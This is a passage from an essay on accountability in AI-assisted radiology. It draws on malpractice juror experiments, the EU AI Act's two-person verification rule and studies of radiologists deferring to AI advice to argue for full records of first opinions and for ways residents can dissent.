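An attending who understands how a resident reached a conclusion still has to decide whether to sign off on it, and someone may later have to answer for the result. Suppose a resident notices a faint bright area on a head scan but dismisses it after seeing that an AI found nothing. The attending signs the report, and the patient turns out to have a haemorrhage. Asking who is responsible can mean who caused the error, who had the authority to stop it, or who is liable for it, in that a court, regulator or employer can penalise them.

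The AI's advice and the resident's change of mind both helped to cause this error. The attending's hasty signature did too, but only if she would have seen the haemorrhage had she looked properly.

The attending has most of the authority, because the report isn't final until she signs it. But to use that authority, she needs time to review the report before doctors act on it. In Poitiers, seniors validated the night's reports the next morning. If doctors treat a patient based on a preliminary report, the resident's judgement is effectively final until the attending reviews it.

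A doctor can cause an error or breach a duty without being liable for malpractice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that malpractice claims in the United States and Germany generally succeed only if the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by that breach. A doctor breaches the duty by failing to do what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. A resident who causes an error by accepting the AI's result is therefore not liable if other careful residents would also have accepted it. An attending who signs without opening the scan has probably breached her duty, but she may escape liability if she would have missed the haemorrhage even if she had opened it.

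Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI, and 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it. Neither answer settles how two radiologists should divide their share of the responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* asked people to judge responsibility for a fictional legal decision. Its three scenarios changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so it can't show which of these mattered to people.

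### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, much as the wildlife tool does with zebras. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be.

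The AI Act's *Recital 73* justifies the two-person rule by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest.

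The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the wording of Article 14 but postponed its start for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The two-person rule doesn't cover high-risk AI in medical devices, for which the Act's general rules on human oversight start on 2 August 2028.

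The hardest word to interpret is "separately". To avoid unnecessary burden and delay, the recital suggests that automatic log entries for the two verifications could be a sufficient record. On the loosest reading, two officers could each look at the same match score and highlighted features and click "confirm". If the highlighted features misled the first officer, they might well mislead the second, and the log would still show two verifications.

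A stricter reading would have each officer decide without seeing the other's answer. That removes a colleague's influence but not the AI's. The officers have to see the AI's match to verify it, but they could compare the two faces before seeing the score or explanation. Better still, the software could show the camera image beside several similar faces from the database without marking the one the AI had chosen. An officer who picked the same face would provide evidence that a click on "confirm" doesn't. The recital doesn't ask for any of this, but the stricter reading fits its purpose better, since a second confirmation gives little protection if it only repeats the first.

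### What people hold against a doctor

Hospital staff have to think about lawsuits as well as regulations. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been involved, what it had found, and whether the jurors learned its error rates. The radiologist's mistake was always the same. These are the results for the brain bleed:

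| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a known share of its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

Support for the patient rose by almost 20 points when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag, but fell by only about six when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. A radiologist who mainly wants to avoid blame should therefore accept every positive flag. If the flag is wrong, the patient may have an unnecessary follow-up scan, which is probably less likely to end in court than a missed bleed.

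The order of reading also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the radiologist rejected the AI's correct flag of a bleed. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist made the same error in both versions of the case. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

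Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They used a scenario that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had tested on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor follows or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts.

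The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so readers can compare the same treatment with and without the AI's agreement.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
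| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose, even though that dose had harmed the patient. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. It was modest, at 0.42 points for American adults with either dose, and every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Still, a senior who sides with the AI has some protection that a junior who opposes it lacks.

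### Whether a record changes the reading

Jurors can hold an AI's flag against a radiologist only if they know about it. Some of the researchers behind the juror studies had earlier tested whether radiologists read X-rays differently when they expect the AI's result to stay on file (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer.

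The AI was a sham, and the researchers chose its answers, making 12 of them wrong (eight false alarms and four missed cancers). They told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would not be saved, and in two others that they would be. In one of those two sessions, a box also marked any area the AI flagged as suspicious. The table covers only the 12 X-rays on which the AI was wrong.

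| Session | False alarms by radiologists | Cancers missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists raised significantly more false alarms when they expected the AI's result to stay on file. They also missed more cancers, but chance could explain that difference. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI feels legally safer when its answer is on record.

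The effect is small. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had guessed that the study was about their own behaviour, so the false-alarm figures come from five people and eight X-rays. With 40 answers per session, a difference of 5.5 points is about two answers. Even if it is real, it accounts for only about a sixth of the rise in false alarms between the session without AI and the one in which the AI result was kept. Most of the rise came from seeing wrong advice at all. They argue, plausibly, that the effect would be larger in practice, where a mistake can have legal consequences, but their experiment can't confirm this.

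The box may allow the record to be kept without the extra errors. The radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers when the result was kept with a box than when it was kept without one. Their false alarms also fell to the same level as when the result was deleted, but that fall could be due to chance. The session with the box always came last, so practice may have helped.

### Protection or deference

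The case for a full record is that it protects juniors. Without one, a wrong report shows only that the resident drafted it and the attending signed it. If the record also includes each person's first opinion and the AI's advice, the resident can show that she examined the scan carefully, that the AI's advice was wrong, and that the attending had the same information. She is then less likely to take all the blame for an error that the AI helped cause and the attending failed to stop.

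The follow-up juror study gives this argument some support, since an unaided first reading reduced the share of jurors siding with the patient by 22 percentage points. But the radiologist in that study had stuck to an opinion. A full record might hurt the resident who dropped her suspicion of a haemorrhage, because it would show that she was right at first and then gave way. A juror could find that harder to forgive than never having seen the haemorrhage. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news site, notes that nobody knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

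The objection is that a record makes both reviewers defer to the AI. The resident accepts a doubtful flag because rejecting it would look bad later. The attending then sees that the resident and the AI agree, and has even less reason to be the only one on record disagreeing. Their agreement, though fully recorded, would be weak evidence that the flag was correct.

Almog's freelancers did the opposite, following the AI less when an evaluator could see them switch to its answers. The difference may depend on whose judgement people fear. The freelancers worried about looking incapable, whereas a radiologist may fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer. In a hospital, the same record could therefore lead a resident to reject good advice before her appraisal and an attending to accept bad advice before signing. This is speculation, but a department could test it by comparing how often each group follows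 the AI before and after the record begins.

On balance, the evidence favours a full record over one that contains only the AI's output. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep AI findings permanently with the images. Readers there already face pressure to defer to the AI, and leaving out their first opinions would only remove the information that helped the radiologist in the juror study. Deleting the AI's results might reduce the pressure slightly, but it would make the tool's mistakes harder for the department or an injured patient to find. The record should include the AI's error rates, since jurors were more lenient when they knew them.

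The claim that a full record protects junior doctors in particular is unproven. Each case in these experiments had only one doctor as defendant, so jurors never had to divide the blame between a resident and the attending who signed her report.

### When the junior objects

Suppose the resident still thinks there is a haemorrhage, but the AI has found none and the attending sides with the AI. In a hospital, the attending can sign anyway. Under the two-person rule in the AI Act, an objection like hers would block action on a match, because both people have to confirm it.

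Giving residents a similar veto wouldn't solve the problem, because a haemorrhage may go untreated if nobody acts on a doubtful head scan. With a doubtful face match, taking no action usually keeps the person in the picture safe from the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Residents need a way to get the scan looked at again without being able to hold up the report indefinitely.

A written dissent gives the attending a reason to look again before she signs, though it doesn't stop the report. If the resident turns out to be right, the attending can't say that nobody mentioned the haemorrhage. Jurors would probably judge the attending more harshly for ignoring the warning and the resident more leniently for giving it, although no one has tested this.

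The dissent would have more effect if it sent the scan to a third reader. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the attending reached her opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an attending who judged separately sided with the AI against the resident 165 times, and the resident was right in 12 of those cases. An attending who saw the AI's answer first sided with it against the resident about 228 times, and the resident was right in 66. Suppose all these cases go to a third reader who sees none of the earlier answers, is right 90% of the time, makes errors independently of those answers and has the final say.

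| How the attending judged | Cases sent on | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 165 | 11 | 15 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 228 | 59 | 16 |

The third reader does slightly more harm than good if the attending's opinion was independent, but prevents many errors if it wasn't. The real benefit would be smaller, because a scan that misled the AI and the attending may also mislead the third reader. Even so, a department with few spare readers could start with dissents where the record shows the attending saw the AI's answer before giving her own.

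Residents also have to be willing to object. The form could ask them to mark "agree" or "disagree" on every final report, so that they can disagree by answering a routine question instead of challenging a superior. This might not be enough if the attending they disagree with also writes their appraisals. Residents who object will often be wrong, and the record will also show those mistakes.

Over time, a department could also use the recorded dissents to check whether attendings rely too heavily on the AI. If residents' objections proved right more often after the department changed its display, it would have reason to suspect that the new display encourages overreliance. This comparison would work only if residents remained equally willing to object. If they became afraid to, they might record only the objections they were sure of, which would prove right more often however attendings used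 the AI.
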